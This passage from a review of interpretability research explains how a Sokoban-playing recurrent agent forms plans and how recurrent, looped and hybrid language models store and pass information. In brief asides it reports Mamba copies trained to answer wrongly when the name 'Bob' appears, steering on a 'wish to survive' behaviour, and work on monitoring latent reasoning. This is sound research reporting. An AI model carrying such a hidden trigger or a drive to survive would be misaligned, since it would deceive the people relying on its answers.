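where $p$ is the probe's weight vector for that direction. They also set the scores of the other directions to zero. With the box probe, this produced the intended move 49.3% of the time. The edits seemed to fail when they would have trapped a box, so the researchers also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked. On this easier test the box probe succeeded 82.5% of the time and the agent probe 20.7%.

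The update rule could also undo an edit. In a nearly empty level, the researchers kept imposing an edited plan for four steps, and the agent followed it. Once they stopped, the agent computed a shorter route and took it.

When the agent stood still for extra thinking time, the chains decoded by the probes grew longer and predicted its later moves better. Six thinking steps raised the share of solved medium levels from 76.6% to 81.3%, and of hard levels from 42.8% to 49.7%. In levels the agent could solve only with this delay, without it the agent pushed the first box onto a goal about four steps too early. The extra time allowed the plan to extend past that first box before the agent made an irreversible move.

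### Pacing before acting

When no one intervenes, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward, which should lead training to eliminate the behavior. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 such cycles in the medium levels, most of which began within the first five steps of a level, and suspected that the agent was using them to gain time to compute.

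The plan did improve faster during cycles. Its F1 score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, compared with 0.60 at matching moments in other levels. This is fairly weak evidence, because plans were worse at the start of cycles (51% against 68%) and had more room to improve. Replacing the cycles with thinking time is a better test. When the researchers forced six thinking steps at the start, about 75% of the early cycles disappeared. When they made the agent stand still for as long as a cycle would have lasted, it then followed the same route for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

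They also trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often the agents did it, while the total number of steps they spent in cycles or standing still stayed roughly constant. Training therefore seems to reward the delay itself, and an agent that can't stand still gets that delay by walking in a circle. Some cycles remained in every test and may be mistakes.

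A probe trained to detect whether the agent was in a cycle scored only 31%, compared with 13% for a constant guess. A catalogue of what the hidden state represents might therefore have no entry for this pacing, which makes sense only in terms of how long the plan takes to form.

### Plans that grow from both ends

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a separately trained DRC with the same number of layers and ticks, but with an 8 by 8 grid of symbols as input instead of a picture. Probes given the 32 numbers at a single square did almost as well as probes also given the numbers at the eight surrounding squares, so the network stores each square's part of the plan at that square.

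Bush and colleagues drew the decoded plan after each tick to see how it formed. Chains of arrows grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, several at a time. In some levels, a chain first took an obvious but blocked route and was then replaced by a longer one. In others, the plan reassigned a box to a different goal. They compare this to bidirectional search, which explores from both the start and the goal until the two explorations meet. The comparison rests on their reading of examples, but they also measured an overall improvement, with the probes' scores rising over the 15 extra ticks when they gave the agent five thinking steps.

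The interventions used hand-made levels with a short route and a long one. Each intervention added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and the direction for the desired move to the first square of the long route. It succeeded only if the agent solved the whole level by the long route. In the third layer, interventions on the agent's route succeeded 98.8% of the time, and interventions on a box's route succeeded 80.6% of the time. Random directions of similar size succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time, respectively.

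Edits to the agent's own path were thus more effective here than edits to a box's path, although they had been much less effective in the 2024 experiments. The design of the levels probably explains the difference. In the hand-made walking levels, the agent must choose a route before it reaches any box. In ordinary levels, the plan for the boxes often determines where the agent must go, and editing only the agent's walking plan leaves the box plan in place.

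Bush and colleagues also examined the agent at every million steps during the first 50 million of training. The versions whose plans the probes could read well were also the ones that benefited from extra thinking time. Both properties improve with training, so the correlation alone doesn't show that one depends on the other, but it is consistent with the results of the interventions.

### From probes to single channels

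A probe combines many numbers, some of which may merely correlate with the plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) returned to the 2024 network, inspected all 96 channels in the layers' outputs by hand, and found that probes were unnecessary. In many channels, which they call *path channels*, strong activity at a square means that a box or the agent will leave that square in one particular direction. Reading these channels takes care because many are offset from the board by a square or two, and some use negative numbers where others use positive ones.

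The table shows their catalogue. The last column shows how often editing the channels according to their labels made the agent switch to a move the researchers had chosen.

| Group | Channels | What activity at a square indicates | Edits that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will leave in the channel's direction | 86.3% |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave in the channel's direction | 53.2% |
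| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of directions | – |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 4 | The agent's next move | 98.9% |
| Next move, across the whole board | 4 | The agent's next move | 99.7% |
| Objects | 8 | A goal, sometimes a box or the agent | – |
| No label | 21 | Unknown | – |

The channels are only slightly better than the 2024 probe for boxes, where the probe succeeded 82.5% of the time, but much better for the agent's own movement, where it succeeded 20.7% of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to steps when the agent was pushing a box, since the channels for its own movement don't determine its actions on those steps.

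Some channels carry the plan for roughly the next ten steps, and others carry it for steps 10 to 50. This helps when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. A short-term channel holds the first push while a long-term channel holds the second. After the first push, the second moves into a short-term channel.

Taufeeque and colleagues had also trained sparse autoencoders on this network in their 2024 study. Each interpretable feature they found was already present in an individual channel, usually at least as cleanly. Sparse autoencoders help when a network mixes features across units, which this network largely did not do.

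Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the path channels hold the plan from one step to the next by setting the channels' stored values to zero and letting the network recompute them in a single step. The channels could still respond to the board and to the other channels, but they lost what they had built up over time. Clearing all 59 path channels (the first three rows of the table) reduced the share of solved medium levels by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Because the two groups differ in size, they also cleared 37 path channels chosen at random, which reduced the share by 41.3%.

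These figures are relative to the intact network's performance. In a related experiment, solving no levels counted as a 100% drop, but the intact network solves only 76.6% of levels, so it could not drop by 100 percentage points. The network therefore solves about 32% of levels with all the path channels cleared, about 69% with the other 37 cleared, and about 45% with 37 random path channels cleared.

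The plan did not depend much on the cell maps, the part of an LSTM that usually serves as its long-term memory. When the researchers replaced these maps with their average values at the start of each step, the solve rate fell by 21%. When they did the same to the output maps, the network solved no levels.

### How the plan forms

Since a plan consists of activity in known channels, the kernels between those channels show how one part of a plan affects another. Let $r(x)$ be the activity for "push right" at square $x$ in a row, and let $u$, $d$ and $l$ be the corresponding activities for up, down and left. A simplified version of the update is

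$$r'(x) = \phi\big(a\,r(x) + b\,r(x-1) + c\,r(x+1) - k\,[u(x)+d(x)+l(x)] + e(x)\big),$$

where $a$, $b$, $c$ and $k$ are positive, $e(x)$ is the contribution of the board itself, and $\phi$ keeps the result within a fixed range. The real network spreads this work over several gates and channels, but it performs the same kinds of operation.

The plan starts with $e(x)$. The layers that read the picture are linear, so Taufeeque and colleagues could multiply the layers' weights together into single kernels that map the picture directly to the path channels. These kernels activate a few squares leading away from each box and a few leading up to each goal, so at this stage the plan consists of short, disconnected pieces.

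The terms with $b$ and $c$ extend the pieces. If the plan is to push a box right from square $x-1$, the box will arrive at $x$, so the forward kernel adds activity for another push right from $x$. The backward kernel extends the plan back from the goal. If a box must be pushed right from $x+1$, it has to reach $x+1$ first, so the kernel adds activity for a push right from $x$, which would bring it there. Taufeeque and colleagues call these *plan extension kernels*. Other kernels produce turns by passing activity between directions. Their weights are smaller, which is why plans tend to continue straight until something blocks them.

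If nothing stopped it, the network would extend its planned paths through walls and past goals. Channels that mark objects and kernels that read the input image add negative activity at these places, which cancels the extension. The kernels contain part of a model of the game because they represent where a push moves a box and which pushes are impossible.

**Pruning.** The extension kernels spread negative activity as readily as positive. If a plan runs into a wall, the negative value there passes back along the path and weakens it square by square. In one 20 by 20 level, a chain growing from the goal reached a junction and continued straight, because the kernels for straight paths are stronger. It then turned a corner and hit a wall. Negative activity travelled back from the wall and weakened the plan at the junction. The other branch then became active and eventually met the chain growing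 from the box.

When the researchers forced the activity at the wall to be positive, the network planned a path straight through it. They repeated this test in 512 levels where part of a plan had lost more than half its activity next to a negative square. Making that square positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels, but in only 48.9% for short-term ones. They point out that negative activity in the short-term channels also helps the network choose between plans and avoid trapping boxes. Backwards pruning therefore explains well how the network revises distant plans, but only partly explains how it revises imminent ones.

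**Competing.** The term with $k$ makes different directions at the same square suppress one another, while $a$ lets each direction sustain itself. Suppose a box can reach its goal equally well by going down then right, or right then down. Both plans appear at the first step with similar activity. The slightly stronger plan weakens the other, which then suppresses it less, so the difference grows until only one plan remains. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the kernels connecting "down" with "right", both plans stayed active. Only short-term channels compete, so the network can hold a plan for later without suppressing it.

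Finally, the network has to turn a path for a box into a move for the agent. To push a box down, the agent must stand on the square above it. One kernel copies activity from a "box down" channel to an "agent down" channel, shifted up by one square. Other channels then pick out the step of the agent's path at its current position and spread that move across the board for the output stage to read. After the move, the new picture shows the agent and perhaps a box in a different place. This change in the input adds activity of the opposite sign to the step just taken, which deletes it from the plan.

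### Why short paths usually win

The agent usually takes the shortest route. The kernels suggest that this happens because a plan grows by about a square each time a layer runs, so a short path usually joins up first and the competition then suppresses the rest. This explanation is simpler than one in which the network stores and compares each plan's length or total step penalty, and neither the labels nor the 2024 probes revealed such a comparison.

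The two explanations predict different choices when a long path has a head start. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with a path of 13 squares and another of 7, and placed both in the initial hidden state with only two squares missing from each. The network chose the longer path. When they left three squares missing from the longer path and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter. The network appears to prefer short paths because shorter plans take less time to form, and an investigator who read the plans at only one moment would not have found this cause.

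### A larger board

The 2024 study found that the same network could solve some levels much larger than those it had trained on. The network's output stage fits only a 10 by 10 board, so Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with simple probes that read the next move from the last layer. They also designed levels in which a box has to go up and down a series of parallel lanes. The network solved these on boards up to 15 by 15 but failed on all larger ones, however long it was given to compute.

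The 2025 study traced the failure to activity in the path channels, which weakens as the plan extends. In a 40 by 40 level, the plan could not get beyond 10 to 15 squares. As a made-up example, if each extension retained 90% of the activity, about 21% would remain after 15 squares and 1.5% after 40. Multiplying the kernel by 1.2 would raise the factor from 0.9 to 1.08, so the activity would no longer fade and only $\phi$ would limit it.

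Taufeeque and colleagues scaled up the kernels that update and maintain the hidden state, and the network solved the 40 by 40 level without retraining. Their main text gives the scaling factor as 1.4, but their detailed account of the experiment gives it as 1.2 and shows the network failing at 1.4, when the plan got stuck in a loop and activity elsewhere on the board changed chaotically. The correct factor is therefore probably 1.2. At that factor, the network also solved the levels with parallel lanes up to 25 by 25.

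This is a demanding test of the explanation, since the explanation led to a change in the weights that repaired behaviour on boards the network had never seen. But the researchers scaled all the recurrent kernels, and scaling only those of the path channels worked less well, so some of the improvement must come from connections outside the part they had explained. The failure at 1.4 also fits their account of pruning, because a network that sustains every path too strongly will have trouble abandoning the wrong ones.

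### Does this count as search?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search. They found no sign that it held two plans at once, and no representation of each plan's value. The number of thinking steps the network needed to solve a level was also unrelated to how much work a standard search algorithm needed to solve it.

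The 2025 results revise part of that account by showing that two plans can be active at once and that a mechanism selects between them. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that activity in the path channels works somewhat like a value, since goals raise it, obstacles lower it, and the option with the highest activity is selected. They also call the network a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues goals through internal reasoning.

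Their experiment with the two unfinished paths makes the comparison with a value harder to accept. The longer path yields less reward, yet it won because it reached the goal with stronger activity. The network therefore compares something closer to how soon and how firmly a path connects than to how good its outcome would be. Bush and colleagues use a looser definition, under which an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. The network meets that definition if cancelling blocked paths counts as evaluation. Whether it meets the stricter one depends on how much a comparison of outcomes can leave out.

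### What the labels explain and what they leave out

The channel labels alone are enough to predict most box moves many steps ahead and to choose an edit that changes the next move. They don't show which of two active plans will survive, how the agent will respond when it finds a path blocked, or why it fails on a large board. To work those out, researchers had to study the weights that move activity between channels, which they could interpret only because they already had the labels. For example, a 3 by 3 grid of weights that shifts activity one square to the right is hard to interpret without knowing that the channel represents pushing a box to the right.

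The catalogue is also incomplete. It leaves 21 channels unlabelled and describes many of the 29 combined channels only roughly, for example as an uncertain mixture of left and down. Taufeeque and colleagues checked the labels by predicting each channel's activity from the objects on the board and the future moves of the boxes and the agent. The predictions correlated with the real activity at 0.66 for the box-movement channels, 0.51 for the agent-movement channels and 0.40 for the unlabelled ones. These are low estimates, because plans that the network represents but does not carry out never appear among the future moves, but much of the activity is still unexplained.

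Some of the agent's behaviour is still unexplained. It sometimes moves one box part of the way, turns to a second and then returns to the first, which saves steps, but nobody knows how the network determines when to switch. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can also change the plan for no apparent reason.

### How far one small network can stand for others

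Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRC(3,3) networks from different starting weights and found path channels and plan extension kernels in all of them, so the mechanism isn't an accident of a single training run. Most of the networks also clearly showed the pattern of competing directions. The team labelled these channels automatically, and the method agreed only moderately with the hand-made labels on the original network (an F1 score of 74%), so the finer details may differ.

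Other architectures solve the same levels differently. In the 2024 study, a probe on a ResNet predicted the directions of future box moves with an F1 score of 84.5%, almost as high as for the DRC. But a ResNet has no hidden state, so it recomputes the whole plan at every step, and its plans did not improve during the episode. A catalogue could list "future box direction" for both networks, although only the DRC builds its plan over time. The LSTM without a spatial layout, which solved 74% of Guez and colleagues' levels, may use yet another method.

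The shape of the DRC's state made it unusually easy to study. Every number in it has a position on the board, so an investigator knows where to look for the plan for a given square. The rules of Sokoban are also local. A push moves a box to a neighbouring square, and a 3 by 3 kernel can express such a rule directly. The same kernel applies to all 100 squares, so an investigator only has to understand it once. The hidden states of the blind navigation agents and of language models that make repeated internal passes are not laid out on a board.

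Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a DRC that plays simplified Pac-Man, which extends the finding to another game, but one still played on a grid. They leave open whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment. Sokoban shows the player the whole board, so the case provides little evidence about how an agent plans when it must also remember what it can no longer see.

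## Language models with a recurrent state

The Sokoban network is recurrent in two ways. It carries a state from one move to the next, and it runs through the same layers three times before each move. Recurrent language models are usually recurrent in only one of these ways. In Mamba and RWKV, a fixed-size state summarises the text so far, much as the corridor agent's state summarises its walk. *Looped* models are transformers that apply the same layers several times before they output each token.

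### Two update rules

A Mamba layer contains many small memories that run side by side. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, write the rule for one of them as

$$h_t = \bar A_t \odot h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^\top h_t + D x_t,$$

$$\bar A_t = e^{-\Delta_t a}, \qquad \bar B_t = \Delta_t B_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the memory's input at token $t$, $y_t$ is its output, and $a$ is a vector of learned positive numbers. The layer recomputes $B_t$, $C_t$ and the positive number $\Delta_t$ at each token, and $\Delta_t$ controls both forgetting and writing. If an entry of $a$ is 1, $\Delta_t = 0.01$ keeps 99% of the old value and writes almost nothing, while $\Delta_t = 3$ keeps 5% and writes strongly.

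The rule is linear in the state, so an investigator can calculate how long an edit lasts. If she adds $\delta$ to the state at token $t$ and the rest of the text is fixed, then $k$ tokens later the state differs by exactly

$$\bar A_{t+k} \odot \cdots \odot \bar A_{t+1} \odot \delta.$$

Every entry of $\bar A$ is below 1, so the difference always shrinks. The trace of an earlier cue shrinks at the same rate, so, unlike the $\tanh$ unit, one of these memories can't erase a disturbance and keep the cue. With a constant input, the memory has a single fixed point. A whole Mamba model can do more because it has nonlinear steps between its layers and takes the words it generates as input.

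RWKV also updates a fixed-size state at each token. The state is a vector in version 4 and a set of matrices in version 5. In both families, an investigator can record each layer's state after every token. She can also record the *residual stream*, the vector that passes up through the layers at each token, with each layer adding its output to it.

For recurrence over depth, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, called Huginn. It computes

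$$e = \mathrm{Prelude}(x), \qquad s_0 \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad p = \mathrm{Coda}(s_r).$$

The prelude and the coda each have two layers and run once. The block $R$ has four layers and runs $r$ times on a state that starts as random noise, so with 32 passes the network is effectively 132 layers deep. An investigator can record the state after every pass, or after each layer within a pass.

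This state normally lasts only while the model works on one token. The next token starts from new noise and gets information about earlier tokens through attention. When Geiping and colleagues started each token from the previous token's last state instead, the model needed one or two fewer passes on average. The looped state is therefore more like the Sokoban network's extra ticks than a memory of earlier tokens.

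### Steering the residual stream and the state

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested three interpretability methods from transformer research on Mamba and RWKV. For steering, they used pairs of prompts. In one prompt of each pair, the model chooses an answer that shows some behaviour, such as a wish to survive, and in the other it chooses the opposite answer. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations on the two prompts.

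Steering had a modest effect. It changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and by at most 0.2 in a transformer of similar size. It had little or no effect on sycophancy and refusal. These figures come from the best layer for each behaviour, so steering at a layer chosen in advance would probably have a smaller effect.

Paulo and colleagues had expected recurrent models to be easier to steer, because all their information about the past passes through a compressed state. They computed the same average difference for the state and added it to the state. This *state steering* also changed behaviour in both models. Combining it with ordinary steering helped only slightly, perhaps because a change to the residual stream already changes the state.

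In one demonstration, they subtracted RWKV's state after an instruction to write in English from its state after an instruction to write in French. They added half of this difference once, at the last token before the reply, and the model told a story in French about a dog. We can't tell from this how long the edit lasted in the state, since the first few French words would themselves make more French likely.

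The other two methods read the residual stream without changing it. The *logit lens* passes an intermediate vector straight to the output stage, skipping the remaining layers, and the *tuned lens* first applies a learned linear correction. The tuned lens gave better predictions than the logit lens at every layer, and they improved steadily with depth, as in transformers. Paulo and colleagues also trained copies of Mamba to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on prompts without the name could still recover the correct answer from prompts containing the name, scoring above 0.70 on harder questions, where chance is 0.5. These two experiments show that information can be read from the residual stream, but only the steering experiments tested an effect on behaviour.

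*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) also used interpretation and steering to improve Mamba. Steered models consistently outperformed the originals, and a redesigned version called Stable-Mamba did best. The redesign changed several things at once without testing each one separately, so Stable-Mamba's success is weaker evidence for the paper's account of the bottlenecks than the steering results are.

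### How a name crosses from one token to another

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied a Mamba model with 370 million parameters and 48 layers. The model had to complete passages such as "Anna, Ben and Clara went to the shop. Clara and Anna gave a drink to", where the answer is the name that appears only once. It was right about 96% of the time. In each layer, information can move between tokens through the state or through a short *convolution*, which mixes each token's vector with those of the few tokens just before it.

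To find the layers that matter, they replaced the input to every layer's convolution with activations from a prompt containing different names. The state receives its input from the convolution, so this stopped information about the original names from passing through either one. They then restored one layer at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90%. Layer 39 was always restored first, and layer 15 was also in every final set.

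Further replacements showed that the convolution in layer 39 moves each name forward by one position, so the name enters the state at the token after it. To test how the layer encodes names, the researchers averaged its inputs for each name, then subtracted one name's average and added another's. The model then favoured the new name more than 95% of the time. The averages were interchangeable between the three positions in the first sentence, but worked much less well when moved between a first mention and a repeat. The convolution in this model reaches back only two tokens, too few to detect a repeat, so an earlier layer must be marking repeated names, though the researchers did not find out how.

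They also didn't know why the shift happens. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) suggests a reason, based on an artificial recall task. Small Mamba models learned to store key-value pairs and return the value when given the key. Their convolutions shifted the keys by one position but not the values, which lined up each key with the value after it. The models' states looked unstructured, but projecting them onto the vocabulary showed a table matching keys to values. The purpose of the shift in the name task remains a guess, because this analysis compares matrices without intervening on them, and names in a sentence aren't keys followed by values.

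### Hybrids of attention and recurrence

Many recent language models are *hybrids*, which combine recurrent layers with some attention and therefore have both a recurrent state and a key-value cache. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) ran a hybrid on a context, deleted either its recurrent state or its cache, and then asked it a question. The table gives the scores for Qwen3.5-4B.

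| Task | Both memories | Attention cache only | Recurrent state only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the value stored under a key | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Give the item at a position in a list | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Answer in the language requested earlier | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.70 |
| Keep to a persona described earlier | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.49 |

Deleting a memory puts the model in an unusual condition, so they also combined the cache from one context with the state from another. Each context had its own dictionary and its own language instruction. In Qwen3.5-4B, the value in every answer came from the context that supplied the cache, and the language came from the one that supplied the state. This division is a strong tendency, but it has exceptions. The largest Falcon-H1 model, with 34 billion parameters, gave such answers in only about 72% of cases, and in the two largest Falcon models the cache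 preserved the persona slightly better than the state did.

With only its recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B still retained the rough topic of a list. After a list of words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", it wrongly reported that a closely associated word such as "sleep" had been on the list 87% of the time, compared with 10% for unrelated words. With both memories, it never made this mistake.

Afendulev and colleagues also warn that much public software silently ignores a restored recurrent state when given the question as one block of tokens. In one model, restoring the state had no effect at all on the output until they fed in the question token by token. An investigator who missed this would conclude that the state contained nothing useful.

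In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) found that some hybrids do use recurrent memory for lookup. They gave models two-step problems, such as a story that says the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, then asks where the ball is. The model has to work out "Alice" and then use it as a key to find her location. The researchers copied the residual stream at the final token from one story into another in which Alice was somewhere else. In Nemotron-H, a hybrid with four attention layers, the answer changed to Alice's location in the second story. The copied vector therefore contained a key that the model still had to look up, as well as a weaker pointer to the fact's position in the list.

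In all twelve models tested, an attention layer turned this key into an answer. After that layer, a probe could still read "Alice" from the residual stream, but copying the vector had much less effect through her name, and no such effect where no attention layer followed. The feature was as easy to name after the layer as before it, but the rest of the network could no longer use it in the same way.

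They then edited the recurrent layers after the last attention layer. In most of these models, a recurrent layer's memory is a matrix,

$$M_t = \lambda_t M_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top, \qquad \text{output}_t = M_t^\top q_t,$$

in which $\lambda_t$ sets how much of the old matrix survives. Each token stores a value $v_t$ under a key $k_t$, and a later token's query $q_t$ retrieves the values whose keys resemble it. They replaced the matrix with one from a story in which Alice and Bob had exchanged places. In four of seven hybrids this shifted the odds towards Alice's new location, by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. In a separate test on two of the models, the answer followed Alice's name rather than the position of the fact in the list.

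The results of the two studies differ less than they seem to, because Afendulev and colleagues counted only exact answers, and the edits by Kale and colleagues usually changed the odds without changing the model's first choice. When Kale and colleagues left out the last attention layer's contribution at the final token, the share of stories in which the edited location became the first choice rose by 22 percentage points for Nemotron-H, but by only 1.4 points for the least affected model. The models also differed, and the lookup worked for places but not for room numbers. Recurrent lookup therefore seems real but weak in these hybrids, which rely mostly on attention to look up information. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) reports a similar division in Qwen3.5, where removing attention did more harm on questions that required retrieval, and removing the recurrent layers did more harm when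 predicting ordinary text.

### What repeated passes do to the state

Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn for 128 passes, took the last state as an approximate resting point, and measured how each token's state approached it. Many states converged, more slowly for tokens in important parts of a question. Others traced *orbits*, circling in several directions at once, as the state did for the token giving the number of eggs in an arithmetic problem. Others, which they call *sliders*, drifted steadily in one direction.

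The researchers suggest that orbits might help with arithmetic and that sliders might count passes, but these are guesses based on a few examples. The same patterns reappeared when the researchers varied the random starting state, so the patterns come from the update rule and the text rather than from that state. They didn't disturb an orbit or a slider to see whether the answer changed.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) compared four looped models on 256 mathematics problems. The states quickly approached fixed points in Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model converted to loop, but kept drifting in Ouro. The vast majority of tokens reached a fixed point, and orbits were rare.

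A converged state can still look as if it is going round in circles. Suppose that the loop has two layers, $B_1$ and $B_2$, and that $X$ is a fixed point of a whole pass, so $B_2(B_1(X)) = X$. If $Y = B_1(X)$, then

$$B_1(B_2(Y)) = B_1(X) = Y,$$

so $Y$ is a fixed point too, for a pass that starts at the second layer. An investigator who records the state once per pass sees it standing still. If she records it after every layer, she sees it alternate between $X$ and $Y$. In an orbit of the kind Geiping and colleagues describe, the state moves even when recorded once per pass.

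The three models that converged receive the prompt again at every pass, whereas Ouro has to carry it in the looped state. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, call these designs re-read loops and carry loops. A one-number example, with state $s$ and prompt input $e$, shows why re-reading can help. Under $s' = 0.5s + e$, the state approaches $2e$ wherever it starts, because each pass halves the effect of the starting value. Under $s' = s$, the starting value never fades. But re-reading isn't sufficient. Blayney and colleagues found that in untrained networks it stabilised most designs but failed to stabilise one that rescales activations the way Ouro does.

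They tested whether stability matters by training small models that differed only in $\rho$, which sets how much of the old state the linear part of each pass retains. Training used eight passes on average and never more than 16. With $\rho = 0.25$, the models' predictions stayed consistent at greater depths and their attention patterns repeated. With $\rho = 1$, the state kept growing, the attention patterns drifted, and predictions got worse beyond the depths used in training. This experiment changes the models' design rather than the state of a finished model, but it isolates the effect of stability much better than comparing Ouro and Huginn, which differ in many ways.

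### Decoding the intermediate passes

Investigators would like to read any reasoning steps a looped model takes before it outputs a word. Blayney and colleagues ran looped models on multiple-choice questions and applied the logit lens and linear probes after every layer of every pass. Within a pass, the probes were most accurate in the middle and the logit lens towards the end, much as in ordinary transformers. In Huginn, the probes' accuracy improved over about the first ten passes and then levelled off.

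In Ouro's later passes, the logit lens became less accurate and then recovered. The early layers appear to convert the state out of the form the output stage can read, and the later layers appear to convert it back. A poor reading midway through a pass therefore doesn't mean that the model has lost the answer. According to Blayney and colleagues, *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu et al., 2025) had already found that logit-lens predictions rise and fall in a cycle as the model repeats its layers.

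These readings track when the final answer becomes available but don't identify intermediate conclusions. Blayney and colleagues also did not edit the decoded states to test them. In the hybrids, Kale and colleagues found an intermediate conclusion, "Alice", and copied it to show that the model used it. A looped model might compute "Alice" in one pass and "garden" in the next, but a probe trained only on final answers would not find "Alice".

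*From Growing to Looping* (2026) did intervene on the layers. Swapping a single layer damaged a fully looped model considerably more than the comparison models, both at predicting the last word of a passage and at tracking the values of variables. The order of computation within the loop therefore matters, but the swap doesn't show what each layer contributes. Olszowiec and colleagues, who examined eight looped models with five interpretability methods, still describe the analysis of such models as in its infancy.

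### Where one reading was enough

Researchers changed the name in Mamba's answer, moved the ball to Alice's new location, and made RWKV write in French after reading a feature at only one moment. For the name and ball experiments, they also had to know which layer and token to edit. A catalogue entry that said only "encodes Alice" would not show where the key stops affecting the answer, but adding the layer and its causal effect fixes this without describing a trajectory.

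The looped models show most clearly why it is useful to follow the state from pass to pass. Both the stable and the unstable models repeated an orderly pattern of attention within the number of passes used in training. The difference between them became important when they ran for longer, as it did for the corridor agents on the way to the junction. An investigator could have predicted the problem by measuring whether the state was settling, but not by listing what it encoded on one pass.

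Comparing two successive passes can also be useful when nobody knows what the state means. Geiping and colleagues stopped Huginn as soon as its predictions almost stopped changing from one pass to the next. It took about 3.5 more passes on moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics, and its score on a conversation benchmark barely fell, from 5.63 to 5.56. The claim that the state's path forms orbits and sliders is more ambitious, and so far nobody has tested it in a comparable way. A researcher could push the state further along a slider and check whether the model behaves as if it had run more passes.

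Nearly all of these results come from text prediction. In most of the experiments, the researchers fixed the text in advance and scored one word or a short reply, so an edit to the state could do little to change what the model read next. In an agent that acts over many steps, an edit can change the next action and therefore the next observation. The formula for how an edit fades in Mamba would then not be enough, because the new observations could restore or reverse the edit.

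## Memory kept in the world, and the loop between agent and environment

An agent can store information outside its weights and hidden state. In the T-maze with the grass or sand cue, it can use its position to remember the cue, by following one wall after grass and the other after sand.

### Pushing two agents to the opposite wall

Déletang and colleagues tested two agents in this maze, one with a recurrent layer and one whose actions depend only on the tiles around it. Both take the most direct route, so they move towards the correct side of the wide corridor soon after seeing the cue and stay there.

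In the experiment, the agent sees the cue and walks freely until it is near the end of the corridor. The researchers then push it to the opposite wall and let it continue. If it has stored the cue internally, it can still head for the correct end, but if it relies on the wall beside it, it should go to the wrong one. They estimate the probability of each outcome from 1,000 simulated runs with the push and 1,000 without.

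| What the agent does | With memory layer | Without memory layer |
|---|---|---|
| Walks on the left after grass | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| Walks on the right after sand | 0.996 | 0.985 |
| Ends on the left after grass | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Ends on the right after sand | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| Ends on the left after grass, despite a push to the right | 0.996 | 0.107 |
| Ends on the right after sand, despite a push to the left | 0.996 | 0.004 |

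The figures 0.996 and 0.004 probably mean "always" and "never". Déletang and colleagues estimated the probabilities starting from a flat prior, so their estimates are never exactly 0 or 1. With 250 runs, for instance, 250 successes would give 251/252, or 0.996, and no successes would give 1/252, or 0.004.

The paper doesn't explain why the agent without a hidden state recovered from about a tenth of the pushes after grass and almost none after sand. This agent can't treat the same tile differently depending on the cue. When it walked to the right side by itself, it nearly always ended on the right, so the pushes after grass probably left it on slightly different tiles from those it normally uses.

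Recordings of ordinary runs couldn't distinguish the two agents because the recordings fit two causal accounts equally well. In one, the cue determines the agent's position and the position determines the turn. In the other, the cue also affects the turn directly, through the hidden state. The accounts make different predictions only when the cue and position don't match, for example when the agent is on the right after grass. Without pushes, that happened in at most about 2% of runs.

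Measuring information doesn't help either. The first two rows of the table imply that the agent's side of the corridor carries about 0.92 of the cue's one bit when the agent has memory, and about 0.91 when it doesn't. The position of the agent with memory therefore records the cue just as well, although that agent doesn't need the record.

A probe could easily mislead an investigator who is cataloguing features. Suppose she trains one to read the cue from the second agent's activations halfway down the corridor. If the agent walks next to a wall, the probe should be right about 99% of the time, because the activations encode which wall is there and the wall predicts the cue. She might then list "the cue was grass" as a feature of a network that stores nothing from one step to the next. The correct entry is "there is a wall on the left", which predicts the cue only because of how the agent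 walks. She could discover the mistake by pushing the agent to the other wall and running the same probe, because its output would change even though the cue had not.

The push tests only the place where the experimenter suspects the agent keeps the information. An agent that had instead moved some object to mark the cue would recover from the push and appear to have an internal memory. To confirm that the memory is internal, the experimenter would also need to intervene on the hidden state. Déletang and colleagues manipulated only the environment and the agent's behaviour, so their method works even on agents whose internals are inaccessible.

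They regard this kind of external memory as a safety problem, because an agent that depends on it can fail when something disturbs its surroundings. The table supports this view, but it also shows why training would produce such an agent. When nobody pushes the agent in the maze, following the wall has no disadvantage and works about 98% of the time.

### Observations that record the past

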